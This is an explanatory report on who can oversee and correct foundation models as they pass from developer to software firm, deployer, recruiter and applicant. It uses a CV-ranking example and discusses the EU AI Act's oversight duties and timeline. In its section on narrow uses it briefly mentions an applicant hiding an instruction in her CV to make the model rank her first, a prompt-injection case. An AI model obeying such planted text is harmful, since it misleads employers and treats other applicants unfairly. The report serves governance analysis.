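# Human oversight of foundation models: who is responsible across development, deployment and use

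## What does human oversight of a foundation model mean?

A foundation model is an AI model that one company trains on broad data and many others adapt to their own tasks. The large language models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT are the best-known kind. EU law uses the term general-purpose AI (GPAI) model for much the same thing. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes GPAI models as foundation models that a developer offers for others to build into their products.

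Human oversight roughly means that people watch an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. It is usually clear who should watch software built for one job and what counts as going wrong, but neither is clear for a foundation model, because several companies stand between the people who trained the model and the person its output affects.

### How a developer makes a foundation model

Training starts with pretraining. The developer collects and cleans a very large body of text, images or other material and trains the model on a task whose answers are already in the material. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next word of a passage. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the next prediction is slightly better. This is called self-supervision. The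 developer can use so much text because nobody has to label it by hand. Pretraining also doesn't require anyone to decide what the model is for.

After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions, so the developer trains it further. This later training includes fine-tuning, which the trade publication Information Security Buzz describes as more training on a smaller, targeted data set. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computation during use, and less from making models bigger. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few companies can afford that, so most companies that sell AI products build on a model someone else trained.

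The developer can then keep the model on its own servers and let customers reach it through an app or a programming interface, so that every request passes through the developer's machines. Or it can publish the weights (the file of trained parameters) for anyone to download and run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model, and that users can more easily remove its safeguards and run it where no one is monitoring.

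Task-specific AI starts with a defined task. A bank that wants to score loan applications, for example, collects past loans with known outcomes, trains a model to predict default and measures how often the predictions are wrong. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, explains why a human reviewer can work with such a tool. The tool has a known accuracy on its task and produces a score or a category. The reviewer adds facts about the case that the tool never had, weighs the tool's known weaknesses and takes responsibility for the decision. A foundation model has no comparable accuracy figure because it has no single task on which to measure it.

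A model is also distinct from the product built on it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews definitions of the two terms in its title from 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and finds the boundary between them unclear nearly everywhere. It proposes that the model is the trained parameters plus the architecture (the fixed structure in which the parameters sit), and that the system is the model plus everything around it, including an interface for inputs and outputs. This distinction can settle who is responsible for a failure. In a Chinese criminal case over a companion app called AlienChat, the court convicted the app's developers of producing obscene material. They were at fault, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components they had added to the system led the model to produce the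 material. Italy's data protection authority faced the opposite problem in 2023, when it blocked ChatGPT over the personal data used in training. The order applied to the service, but the data may already have been embedded in the model.

### The life of a model, with an example

Suppose a developer trains a language model. A software firm uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and a retailer buys the tool. One of the retailer's recruiters works from the rankings, and an applicant near the bottom is rejected. These parties make up what policy writers call the value chain, and they become involved with the model at different points.

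*Data and training.* The developer's staff alone decide which texts to include, what to filter out and which kinds of answer to reward. Probably nobody is thinking about recruitment at this stage, but this is when the model learns whatever it does about names, schools and career gaps.

Before release, the developer's staff, sometimes with outside evaluators, test the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. The gap matters more for a foundation model than for a loan-scoring model, because the loan-scoring model is tested on a task similar to the one it will perform.

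*Release.* The developer chooses between an interface and open weights, and sets the terms of use.

*Adaptation.* The software firm takes over and writes the model's standing instructions for ranking CVs, connects it to a database of applications and designs the recruiter's screen. The firm may also fine-tune the model on past hiring decisions, which would make it a downstream modifier, a company that changes a model someone else trained. Under the definition Sun and colleagues propose, the instructions and the screen are part of the system, whereas fine-tuning can alter the model itself.

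During deployment, the retailer decides which vacancies to use the tool for, which employee looks at the results and how long she has for each one.

The recruiter can monitor individual rankings, while the retailer can monitor hiring totals and complaints. Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, system providers are also expected to collect and review experience from the use of their systems, so that they notice when something needs correcting.

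In an update, the developer releases a new version of the model, and the software firm moves its tool to that version or finds that the developer has already moved it.

The developer retires an old version by switching it off, and everyone who built on it has to find a replacement. The developer cannot switch off downloaded weights, so the software firm could go on running a model years after its maker abandoned it.

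These stages overlap and repeat. A model may be on its third update while the retailer is still rolling out a tool that the software firm tested on the first version.

### Run-time and institutional oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of human oversight, drawn from a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It describes oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation must assign to particular people, whom it must also train. Those people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Under this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. To intervene, overseers need enough understanding to recognise that something is wrong and enough causal power to do something about it.

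The definition concerns the use of an AI system "for a specific task". The CV tool has such a task but the underlying model does not, so under this definition a person can oversee the tool, but it is hard to see what overseeing the model alone would involve. Part of the answer is that people supervise models in ways that do not involve watching any particular output.

Human oversight can be run-time or institutional. In run-time oversight, a person watches a system in use and can correct, ignore or stop it, as when a recruiter moves a badly ranked applicant back up the list. In institutional oversight, boards, auditors and public authorities supervise the system and its makers. For example, an auditor may test whether a hiring tool marks down applicants with foreign degrees, or a regulator may demand the developer's test results. Institutional oversight can cover the foundation model itself,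 because a regulator can ask how the developer trained it without first determining how it will be used.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight slightly differently, into three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient provides real-time oversight, and an officer who uses patient reports to order retraining provides compliance oversight. These layers correspond fairly closely to run-time and institutional oversight. The 'systemic' layer falls between them and involves a system designer who follows performance over many cases, notices a drift and retrains the model. The designer works inside the company that others are supposed to supervise, but acts on weeks of data rather than on a single patient. In the hiring example, this would be an engineer at the software firm, whose role is easy to overlook.

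Run-time oversight comes in degrees, which the literature describes by where the human stands relative to the loop of automated decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual definitions:

- A human *in* the loop approves each decision. No rejection goes out until the recruiter has confirmed it.
- A human *on* the loop monitors and intervenes in exceptions. The tool sends the rejections by itself, while the recruiter watches and can halt one.
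- A human *over* the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. The retailer's head of hiring decides what the tool should look for and checks the totals each quarter, without looking at individual applicants.

The third position overlaps with institutional oversight, and writers do not agree on its name. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) calls it "human-in-command" and proposes choosing among the three positions by a risk assessment for each sector. The three do not necessarily form a scale from strong to weak, with "in the loop" the safest. A recruiter who confirms four hundred rejections in an afternoon is in the loop, but an applicant might be better off with a head of hiring who studies the totals carefully.

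### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, think much of the confusion comes from using one word for two activities. They reserve *control* for operational measures taken beforehand or in real time to prevent a failure. *Oversight* is either policy and governance or action after the fact, and it mostly serves to detect failures, repair them or give people a reason to avoid the next one. They suggest "supervision" as a term for the two together. The distinction has a precedent in research on company boards, where control means the capacity to start, constrain or stop an action, and oversight means monitoring what other people do.

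In the hiring example, stripping dates of birth from CVs before the model reads them is control, and requiring a recruiter to approve each rejection is human control. An applicant's right to appeal to a person is oversight. So is red-teaming, in which testers attack a model before release to find its weaknesses. Red-teaming illustrates the proposal's main point, that oversight meant to prevent harm must be combined with control. If testers find that the model marks down women, someone must still change the model or keep it off the market to prevent the harm.

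Manheim and Homewood argue that having a human in the loop is little evidence of real oversight. An organisation can employ someone to approve what the software has already decided, with no real room for her own judgement, so that an automated process only appears to be overseen. They want whoever develops or deploys a system to argue, for each risk, that the supervision is sufficient, and to admit when no method of supervision is.

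The line between oversight and control is not firm. In the paper's example, an inspector works at the end of an automated production line. She oversees the system from outside if it includes only the machines, but she is a control within it if it includes the whole plant. Management decides where to draw that boundary. The paper also uses the term "active oversight" for a person monitoring in real time, although intervening would itself be control.

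EU law does not distinguish between oversight and control. Human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act includes intervening while the system is running, which Manheim and Homewood would call control. Adopting their terms would mean renaming the legal duty throughout this report. "Oversight" therefore has its wide legal sense here, with "run-time" or "institutional" added where the difference matters, and "control" means the power to change or stop something. It is still useful to ask, as they do, what a person said to oversee a system can actually change.

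Researchers also disagree about when oversight begins. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* places human oversight in a single layer of the life cycle, while risk management and audit span the whole life cycle. Manheim and Homewood would start much earlier, by including the oversight plan in the design requirements. The first approach suits the recruiter's kind of oversight, but for a foundation model it leaves out most of what the developer does.

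### Roles and dates in the EU AI Act

The AI Act gives duties to three parties in the example, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines their roles. A *provider* develops an AI system or a GPAI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. The model developer is the provider of a GPAI model, and the software firm is the provider of an AI system. A *deployer*, here the retailer, is an organisation or person using an AI system under its own authority, except for private purposes. The recruiter is the end user and the applicant is the affected person, but Article 3 defines neither term.

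The law distinguishes a GPAI model by its generality. It can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and others can integrate it into many kinds of system. Under the legal definition, self-supervision is a typical way to train such a model but not a condition. A *GPAI system*, for example a chat assistant, is built on a GPAI model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. If the software firm has confined the CV tool to ranking, the tool is an ordinary system built on a general model. The European Commission treats agents, which use tools to carry out several steps without approval of each one, as AI systems that typically contain a GPAI model, not as a separate category.

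One company can hold several roles. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* guide stresses that the model's provider and the system's provider may be different businesses, with duties at both levels, but they may also be the same one. If the developer sold its own CV tool, it would be the provider of both the model and the system. A retailer that built a tool for its own recruiters would be both the system's provider and its deployer.

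The strictest duties on systems apply to high-risk uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among them. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign competent people to do so. Neither article applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. That regulation is dated 8 July 2026 in the Official Journal and came into force on 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the delay to late technical standards for high-risk systems. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by October 2026. (The briefing wrongly dates the regulation's adoption to 29 May, before the Parliament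 settled its position on 16 June and the Council decided on 29 June.)

The timetable now runs as follows, according to the amended text and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy rules and the first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of GPAI models |
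| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency; enforcement starts, also for GPAI models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material; labelling deadline for content generators already on the market |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in the listed sensitive uses, including employment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |
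| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

As of December 2026, the developer in the hiring example has duties that the Commission can enforce, while the duties of the software firm and the retailer will not begin for another year. The wait could be much longer for some tools, because under the amended Article 111 a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A retailer that buys the CV tool in 2026 and keeps it unchanged might use it for years without any duty under the Act to have a person oversee it. The retailer must already take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, and data protection law gives some protection against purely automated decisions.

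## Why do oversight rules written for task-specific AI fit poorly?

Engineers call the human supervision of automatic machinery supervisory control, and the practice is much older than the AI Act. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reviews this tradition and divides the supervisor's job into five steps: planning the task, programming the machine, monitoring it, intervening when something fails, and learning from the experience. Monitoring depends on planning. The supervisor can recognise a failure because she, or whoever briefed her, decided beforehand what the machine was supposed to do.

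The AI Act keeps roughly this template but divides it between two organisations. The provider plans and builds, the deployer's staff monitor and intervene, and the provider gives the deployer the plan in written instructions. This is reasonable for a loan-scoring model, but the provider of a foundation model may have no plan to write down.

### What Articles 14 and 26 assume

Article 14 covers the provider's half of the oversight duties, which in the hiring example falls to the software firm. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the firm must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that arise from the system's intended purpose or from misuse the firm could reasonably foresee. The firm therefore needs to know the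 system's purpose before it can list the risks. It then picks measures that suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. It can build these measures into the product or leave them for the retailer to carry out, but it must identify them all before the system goes on the market.

The measures must enable the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

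- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

For most of the items on this list, the overseer needs something to compare the system's performance against. An anomaly is a departure from expected performance, so somebody has to tell the overseer what to expect. Even the stop button is of little use if the overseer doesn't know when to press it.

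The most specific rule in Article 14 concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Lawmakers could be that precise because they knew the task and a second person can check a match.

The reference point comes from the instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must include the intended purpose, the accuracy the provider found in testing, the metrics it used and any foreseeable circumstances that could change the result. They must also include the oversight measures and, where appropriate, the system's performance on particular groups of people and specifications for the input data. Article 15 repeats the duty to declare accuracy levels and, according to the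 European Commission's *Article 15* page, also requires a system to perform consistently throughout its life.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the retailer, as deployer, must use the system as the instructions direct and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. It must also monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

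The retailer may organise its own staff as it likes, but they carry out the measures the provider indicated. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the monitoring duty as passive, and doubts that the duty to follow instructions clearly extends to setting up complex oversight mechanisms. Little in Article 26 therefore obliges the retailer to fill gaps in the provider's instructions. The European standard meant to put Articles 12 to 14 into practice, prEN 18229-1, was still a draft when *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) discussed it. A standard could specify how to report an error rate, but the provider would still need a task on which to measure it.

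American bank regulators start from similar assumptions but have been more open about where those assumptions stop applying. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three agencies issued together in April 2026, recommends that banks begin development with a clear statement of purpose, test whether the model performs as intended, and later compare its outputs with actual outcomes. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to work out suitable controls for them. The same package withdrew 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, the US regulator of national banks. The guidance is advisory, and the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including the kinds they excluded. The EU, by contrast, will apply Articles 13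 to 15 and 26 to any high-risk system, whatever type of model it uses.

### A loan officer with two tools

Suppose a bank has a model that flags loan applicants who are likely to default. It tests the model on 10,000 past borrowers whose records it kept out of the training data. Of these, 9,000 repaid and 1,000 defaulted. The model flags 700 of those who defaulted and 900 of those who repaid, a false-positive rate of 10%.

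A loan officer can act on these figures. Of the 1,600 people the model flagged, 900 repaid, so more than half the flags were wrong, and she should treat a flag as a reason to reread the file. The model flags about 16% of applicants, so if that share rises to 25% one month, she knows that either the applicants have changed or something has broken. The bank can also tell her which inputs are valid. If it tested the model only on salaried people with two years of credit history, she should assess a newly arrived freelancer without the score.

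Now suppose she pastes applications into a general chat assistant and asks it whether to lend. The table gives illustrative examples of what each tool's provider could tell her under the main headings of Article 13.

| | Credit-scoring model | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate the risk that an applicant defaults | Help with writing, analysis, coding and much else |
| Accuracy | 10% false positives on 10,000 past loans | Scores on general benchmarks |
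| Valid inputs | Salaried applicants with two years of credit history | Text and files up to a certain length |
| Performance by group | Error rates by sex and age band | Results of general bias tests |
| When to distrust it | Missing fields, incomes outside the tested range | Known weaknesses, such as invented facts |

Even if everything in the right-hand column is true and useful, the officer can't work out from it how often the assistant's advice on loans is wrong, or whether this application is one it handles badly. She is left with a general instruction to check the output. Tsamados and colleagues add that operators have trouble knowing what to expect from foundation models, and therefore what would count as abnormal, because the models don't always give the same output for the same input and their range of possible behaviour is close to unlimited. Some of what they wrote in 2024 about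 the models' weak reasoning is out of date, but this point has held up better, because a stronger model could give better advice on loans and still leave the officer without an error rate for loans.

If a bank uses an assistant for lending but the provider never offered it for that purpose, the provider had no reason to write instructions for lending. Article 25 may then make the bank the provider of a high-risk system.

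### Four differences

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) attributes the poor fit of many such rules to lawmakers, who often confuse AI built for a particular task with general-purpose models trained without one. A New Mexico bill defined AI broadly enough to include systems that generate content, yet it required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. That requirement makes sense for a loan model with a list of input variables but very little sense for a chatbot. A New York bill made the opposite mistake by defining AI as software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, then including rules on the theft of model weights that were evidently written for generative models.

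The paper identifies four differences that matter for regulation.

Task-specific tools for hiring, lending and tenant screening all help someone make a decision about a person. They raise much the same worries about fairness, transparency and accountability, so one law can cover them all, as Colorado's 2024 act tried to do. A general-purpose model can do those jobs too, but it can also write children's stories, draft contracts and produce computer code. The concerns are then whether the story suits a child, whether the contract cites cases that don't exist and whether the code has security holes. These uses share mostly technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. Those features are poor guides to harm, so rules aimed at the model end up being what Wang and colleagues call "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A threshold based on computing power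 could miss a misinformation bot that took little computing power to train and catch a harmless climate model.

They would generally prefer to regulate uses, but they make an exception for severe risks such as help with biological weapons. This exception seems important because a model's ability to explain how to grow a pathogen is a worry whichever product contains it. For that kind of risk, the model is not a bad target for regulation.

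**Evaluation.** This difference affects the loan officer most directly. It depends on three properties that tests of task-specific AI normally have.

Such tests are *targeted*, meaning they measure how well a model does the one thing it was trained to do, usually on a holdout set like the bank's 10,000 borrowers. Developers train a language model to predict text, but hardly anyone cares how well it does that for its own sake. Evaluators instead test general abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions. They hope the scores carry over to real work, but the paper calls that link "tenuous".

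Task-specific AI systems are also *well scoped*, meaning that evaluators can define their inputs and uses in advance and test across that range. Nobody can do this for a model that accepts any text. Fine-tuning and prompting also change how the model behaves, sometimes unpredictably, so testing a few set-ups gives limited information about the thousands that customers will build.

Finally, they are *reproducible*, meaning that a second evaluator with the same inputs, outputs and metrics gets the same result. The same version of a general-purpose model can behave quite differently on what looks like the same task when someone words the request differently. Reproducibility seems less completely lost than the other two properties, because two laboratories that run the same questions with the same prompts on the same version should get similar scores. But they can't promise those scores to a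 customer who writes her own prompts.

These problems stem from what Wang and colleagues call the "framing trap", a term from earlier work by Selbst and others for judging software apart from the people and organisation around it. An evaluator of a loan model can avoid the trap by studying the bank, but an evaluator of a foundation model usually can't, because there are too many organisations to study and most have not started using the model yet. The paper's example is California's vetoed bill S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling "critical harm". Wang and colleagues object that such an assessment leaves out the users, products and procedures through which harm happens.

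This is convincing as a general warning about tests before release but weaker as a criticism of that particular bill, partly because they make an exception for catastrophic risks. A developer can test whether a model gives competent help with a dangerous pathogen without knowing which product the model will end up in. The result would be useful even though it would not give the probability of a disaster.

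General-purpose models raise new legal concerns. Copyright was a minor issue for loan models, because it could arise over their training data but not over output resembling someone's book or painting. General-purpose models can produce such output, and authors have sued over it. People have also brought libel claims over false statements that models generated, criminals have used cloned voices for fraud, and security experts worry about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each field has its own law and specialists, who don't necessarily think alike. Copyright lawyers argue about originality and fair use, while biosecurity experts are used to taking precautions before they know how large a danger is.

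Wang and colleagues conclude that a single AI policy would leave out some of the people who know most. Article 26's requirement that overseers have the "necessary competence" is also harder to meet for a general-purpose system. The overseer of the credit-scoring model needs to understand lending and discrimination law. Someone who oversees a general assistant for a whole company might need to spot a copied passage in one answer, a false accusation in the next and a security hole in the third, a range that would be hard to cover in a training course.

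**A distributed value chain.** Developers of task-specific AI often built it together with the customer, so both knew, or could have foreseen, what might go wrong. A foundation model's developer is further from the eventual harm and may be unable to foresee it, and courts rarely hold people liable for what they could not foresee. There are also more companies in between, some adapting the model and others building it into products.

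Product liability law already deals with long supply chains, so having more parties isn't necessarily a problem. Under one American doctrine, the supplier of a component is normally responsible only if the component was defective, if integrating it made it defective or if the supplier took a substantial part in the integration. Wang and colleagues think this approach stops working when the component itself is modified, because a court can't simply separate the original model from a company's fine-tuning. Models also cross borders easily, so a company may adapt one in a country with different rules from the one where its developer trained it. Wang and colleagues still don't excuse developers, who are few and keep control over the core of the system.

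### Was task-specific AI ever so tidy?

The argument compares general-purpose models with an idealized version of task-specific AI that many real systems did not match. American bank regulators caution against using a model beyond its intended purpose, and recommend extra analysis when a bank does so anyway. They also note that a bank may not get the code, data or methodology behind a model it buys from a vendor. They give no figures on how common either problem is, but they presumably had some reason to include both in a short document.

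Even the false-positive rate in the loan example is less reliable than it seems, because the bank can only test the model on people who got a loan. It never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid, and those are the people a false positive hurts.

A clear purpose does not guarantee good oversight either. The US Patriot missile system had a narrow job, yet it fired on friendly forces. Tsamados and colleagues report that an Army investigation found that training standards were missing, procedures for autonomous operation were unclear, and operators commonly lost track of what was in the air.

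Wang and colleagues concede that evaluating task-specific systems still involves technical and institutional problems. They also mention transfer learning, in which a developer adapts an existing model to a related task with a small amount of new data, but say that developers of predictive systems use it less because rebuilding the model is simpler.

Rules for task-specific AI assumed that models would stay within their intended use more than they do, but they gave auditors a written purpose to check each use against. If a bank takes a model built for car loans and uses it for mortgages, an auditor can say that the bank has gone outside the model's written purpose, and the bank can then test the model again for that use. When an employee asks a general assistant about mortgages, the employee has not gone outside any written purpose, so nothing prompts anyone to run a new test.

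### What a narrow use restores

A more serious objection is that companies often use a general model for one job. The CV tool, for example, only ranks applicants, so the software firm can collect CVs, decide what a good ranking looks like, measure the errors and write proper instructions.

In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked through a case much like this one with a bank's software and compliance teams. Their hypothetical system uses another company's general model, without fine-tuning, to read CVs, score applicants and produce a shortlist. They turned Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's annex on technical documentation into 94 requirements and 488 questions for the system's provider. The provider could answer a fair number of these through its own testing. For instance, it could remove one item at a time from a CV to see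 how the score changes, or submit varied applicant profiles to look for bias. It could also tell recruiters which languages and CV formats it had tested. Other answers depend on what the model's developer is willing to disclose. Punzi and colleagues have yet to evaluate this toolkit of requirements and questions with users in real settings, so it is better evidence of what a provider would have to document than of whether providers can do so.

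Of the three properties, the target is restored most fully. The scope is restored only in part, because an applicant can still write anything in a CV, including a hidden instruction to the model to rank her first. Results should be reproducible as long as the firm keeps its prompts fixed and the developer does not change the model.

Wang and colleagues anticipate the objection and answer that all their points still apply to a general-purpose model fine-tuned for a prediction task. That seems right about the value chain, since the software firm still didn't train the model and may know little about how it was trained. The answer seems too strong about evaluation, because their own account of the framing trap implies that harm shows up in the combination of model and application, which the software firm can test.

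*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a paper on policing, gives a different reason to doubt that a narrow use is enough. Reviewers of older tools never had to check the tools' working. The paper argues that a general-purpose model takes over the analysis itself, so checking it properly uses up the time it was meant to save. If a detective asks for a summary of a case file, they can be sure that it omits nothing important only by reading the file. The paper concludes that it is incoherent to expect both the productivity and the safety.

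This probably goes too far, because it depends on how much easier it is to check a piece of work than to do it. A detective can look up a quotation in seconds, but finding an omission could take her all day. A recruiter can check one applicant's score by reading one CV, but to confirm that the top ten are the best, she would have to read all four hundred. She would have had the same problem with an old-fashioned ranking tool, but the problem grows as people delegate more work, and they delegate more to general-purpose models.

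### Differences of kind and of degree

Wang and colleagues aim to separate differences of degree from differences in kind, but they do not classify each of their four differences. The missing evaluation target looks like a difference in kind, at least for the model by itself. More money and testing would improve the benchmarks, but they would not produce a false-positive rate for a model that has no task. Generality also looks like a difference in kind, because a provider can't fill in the first line of the instructions without a purpose. Both differences largely disappear when a provider commits a model to one use. They remain for a general assistant, and they may grow as the assistant becomes more capable, because people will find more uses for it.

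Only some of the legal concerns about foundation models involve new risks. A foundation model might help someone build a weapon, for example, which a credit-scoring model could not do. For oversight, these concerns mainly mean that more kinds of experts have to take part. This is expensive and awkward, but it doesn't undermine the idea of oversight.

The value chain for foundation models differs from that for task-specific AI mostly in degree. Banks were buying models they couldn't inspect long before chatbots. Fine-tuning comes closest to an exception, because afterwards nobody can cleanly separate the developer's part from the modifier's, but even there Wang and colleagues expect lawsuits to be longer and costlier rather than impossible to decide. A difference of degree can still be large enough to make a rule fail in practice. Under Article 14, for example, the software firm is supposed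 to explain the CV tool's limits to the retailer, but it can only pass on what it has found out itself or what the developer has told it.

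## What can each party in the chain see and change?

The company that can tell when the CV tool ranks people badly is often not the one that can correct it. The retailer's recruiter may notice that good candidates keep ending up near the bottom, but she can't retrain the model, and the engineers who could have probably never heard of the retailer.

### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible for it. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in 1996, because groups usually write software together and often use components others developed. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, start from her argument but think cloud computing has made the problem harder. A software vendor used to combine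 the components and deliver a finished product. Now each company tends to keep its component on its own servers and sell access to it, so the product works only while several companies' systems exchange data. Even a home thermostat may depend on a weather service, which depends on thermometers other people own.

Cobbe and colleagues use the term *algorithmic supply chain* for an arrangement in which several parties contribute to producing, deploying and using an AI technology. They describe four features of these chains. The parties depend on one another's work. Both the parties and the data flows between them keep changing. The major providers operate across many markets and both make and distribute the technology. The chains increasingly rely on a few of these providers.

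A company in the chain often knows little about anyone more than a step or two away, a limit Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon". They treat accountability as a procedure in which a party explains its conduct to a body such as a regulator, which can then impose consequences. This doesn't work when the regulator doesn't know that a company is involved, or when the company would have to explain what an unknown supplier did.

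A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, takes the paper to show that often no single entity can legitimately answer for an algorithm's conclusion, although most proposed rules assume that one exists. The paper itself makes the more cautious claim that a single organisation may still be the right one to hold to account, but that it is much harder to identify. That seems right for the hiring example, where the retailer can answer for having used the tool even if it can't explain a ranking.

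Cobbe and colleagues offered no concrete remedies. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, addressed similar questions for UK policymakers the same year, and later researchers have tried to map the chains. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, started from 36 large model developers, searched the web month by month from November 2022, and used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 documents. They found about 9,700 organisations. The supply chain looks more like a network than a line, because a company can supply another in one deal and be its customer in the next, and data from users often flows back to improve the models.

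Public documents leave out private deals, however, and the map is most complete around the large developers. A contract between a small software firm and a retailer would probably not appear in it, so researchers know least about the part of the chain closest to the applicant.

### Who holds which lever

The table shows what each party in the hiring example can usually see and change. It applies when the software firm accesses the model through the developer's interface and has not fine-tuned it. Contracts can change many of the entries.

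| Lever | Model developer | Software firm (system provider) | Retailer (deployer) | Recruiter (end user) | Applicant (affected person) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Chooses it and can change it | Sees what the developer discloses | Sees what the firm passes on | No access | No access |
| Weights | Can retrain them | No access | No access | No access | No access |
| System instructions | May add its own | Writes the tool's instructions | May set hiring criteria | Usually can't see them | No access |
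| Connected data and tools | Sees what arrives in requests | Chooses and connects them | Supplies the applications | Sees the CVs | Supplies her own CV |
| Usage logs | Requests and responses, if it keeps them | The tool's own logs | Logs under its control | Rankings on her screen | Normally none |
| Power to withdraw access | Can cut off the firm | Can cut off the retailer | Can stop using the tool | Can disregard a ranking | None, but can complain |
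| Knowledge of local context | Almost none | Knows recruitment in general | Knows the job and the area | Knows the job and reads some CVs | Knows her own history |
| Contact with the person harmed | None | Usually none | Direct | Often direct | Is that person |

Only the developer knows in any detail what the training data contains. It can choose different data for the next model, but this is a slow way to correct a fault in one product.

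Changing the weights can greatly alter a model's behaviour, but it is hard to do precisely. If the developer retrains the model to treat CVs better, the model changes for every other customer too, and may get worse at something else. Inspecting the weights is also of limited help, because nobody can find out why one applicant came 380th by reading through billions of numbers.

System instructions are much easier to change. But *Position is Power* (2025), a study of how such instructions introduce bias, points out that each organisation in the chain can add its own, often without the others knowing. If the CV tool began to mark down older applicants, the software firm might not be able to tell whether the cause was its own instructions, the developer's or a combination of the two.

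The software firm also decides which databases and tools the model can use, while the retailer supplies much of what is in them. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank CERRE (Centre on Regulation in Europe), Schnurr (2026) notes that some inputs are fairly stable and others change constantly. A company may fine-tune a model once but update the documents the model consults every day. A tool that passed its tests in March could therefore be working from quite different material in June, even if nobody has changed the model.

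Each company logs its own part of the process. According to Schnurr, a system provider that uses a model through an interface typically has no access to the logs on the model's side. The software firm can still record what it sent and what came back, which is enough to investigate many bad rankings. But it can't see what happened in between, such as whether one of the developer's filters altered the request.

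Withdrawing access is the one measure nearly every party can take in some form, but its effects vary widely. The recruiter can disregard one ranking without harming anyone else. If the developer closes the software firm's account, every employer that uses the tool loses it, including those that had no problem with it. The developer's power is therefore better suited to stopping serious abuse than to correcting an error in one hiring round.

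Local context makes an error recognisable. The retailer may know that the vacancy is in a town where the largest employer closed last year, so gaps in local CVs mean very little. The developer has no reason to know this. The retailer is also the company the applicant will contact if she thinks the decision was unfair. She knows her own history better than anyone but normally sees only her own result, so she can't tell whether the tool treats others the same way.

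### A rejected applicant

Suppose a job applicant spent two years caring for her father, and the tool ranks her near the bottom because of the gap in her CV. She complains, and the recruiter rereads her CV and moves her up the list. But the tool will still rank the next applicant with a similar gap near the bottom.

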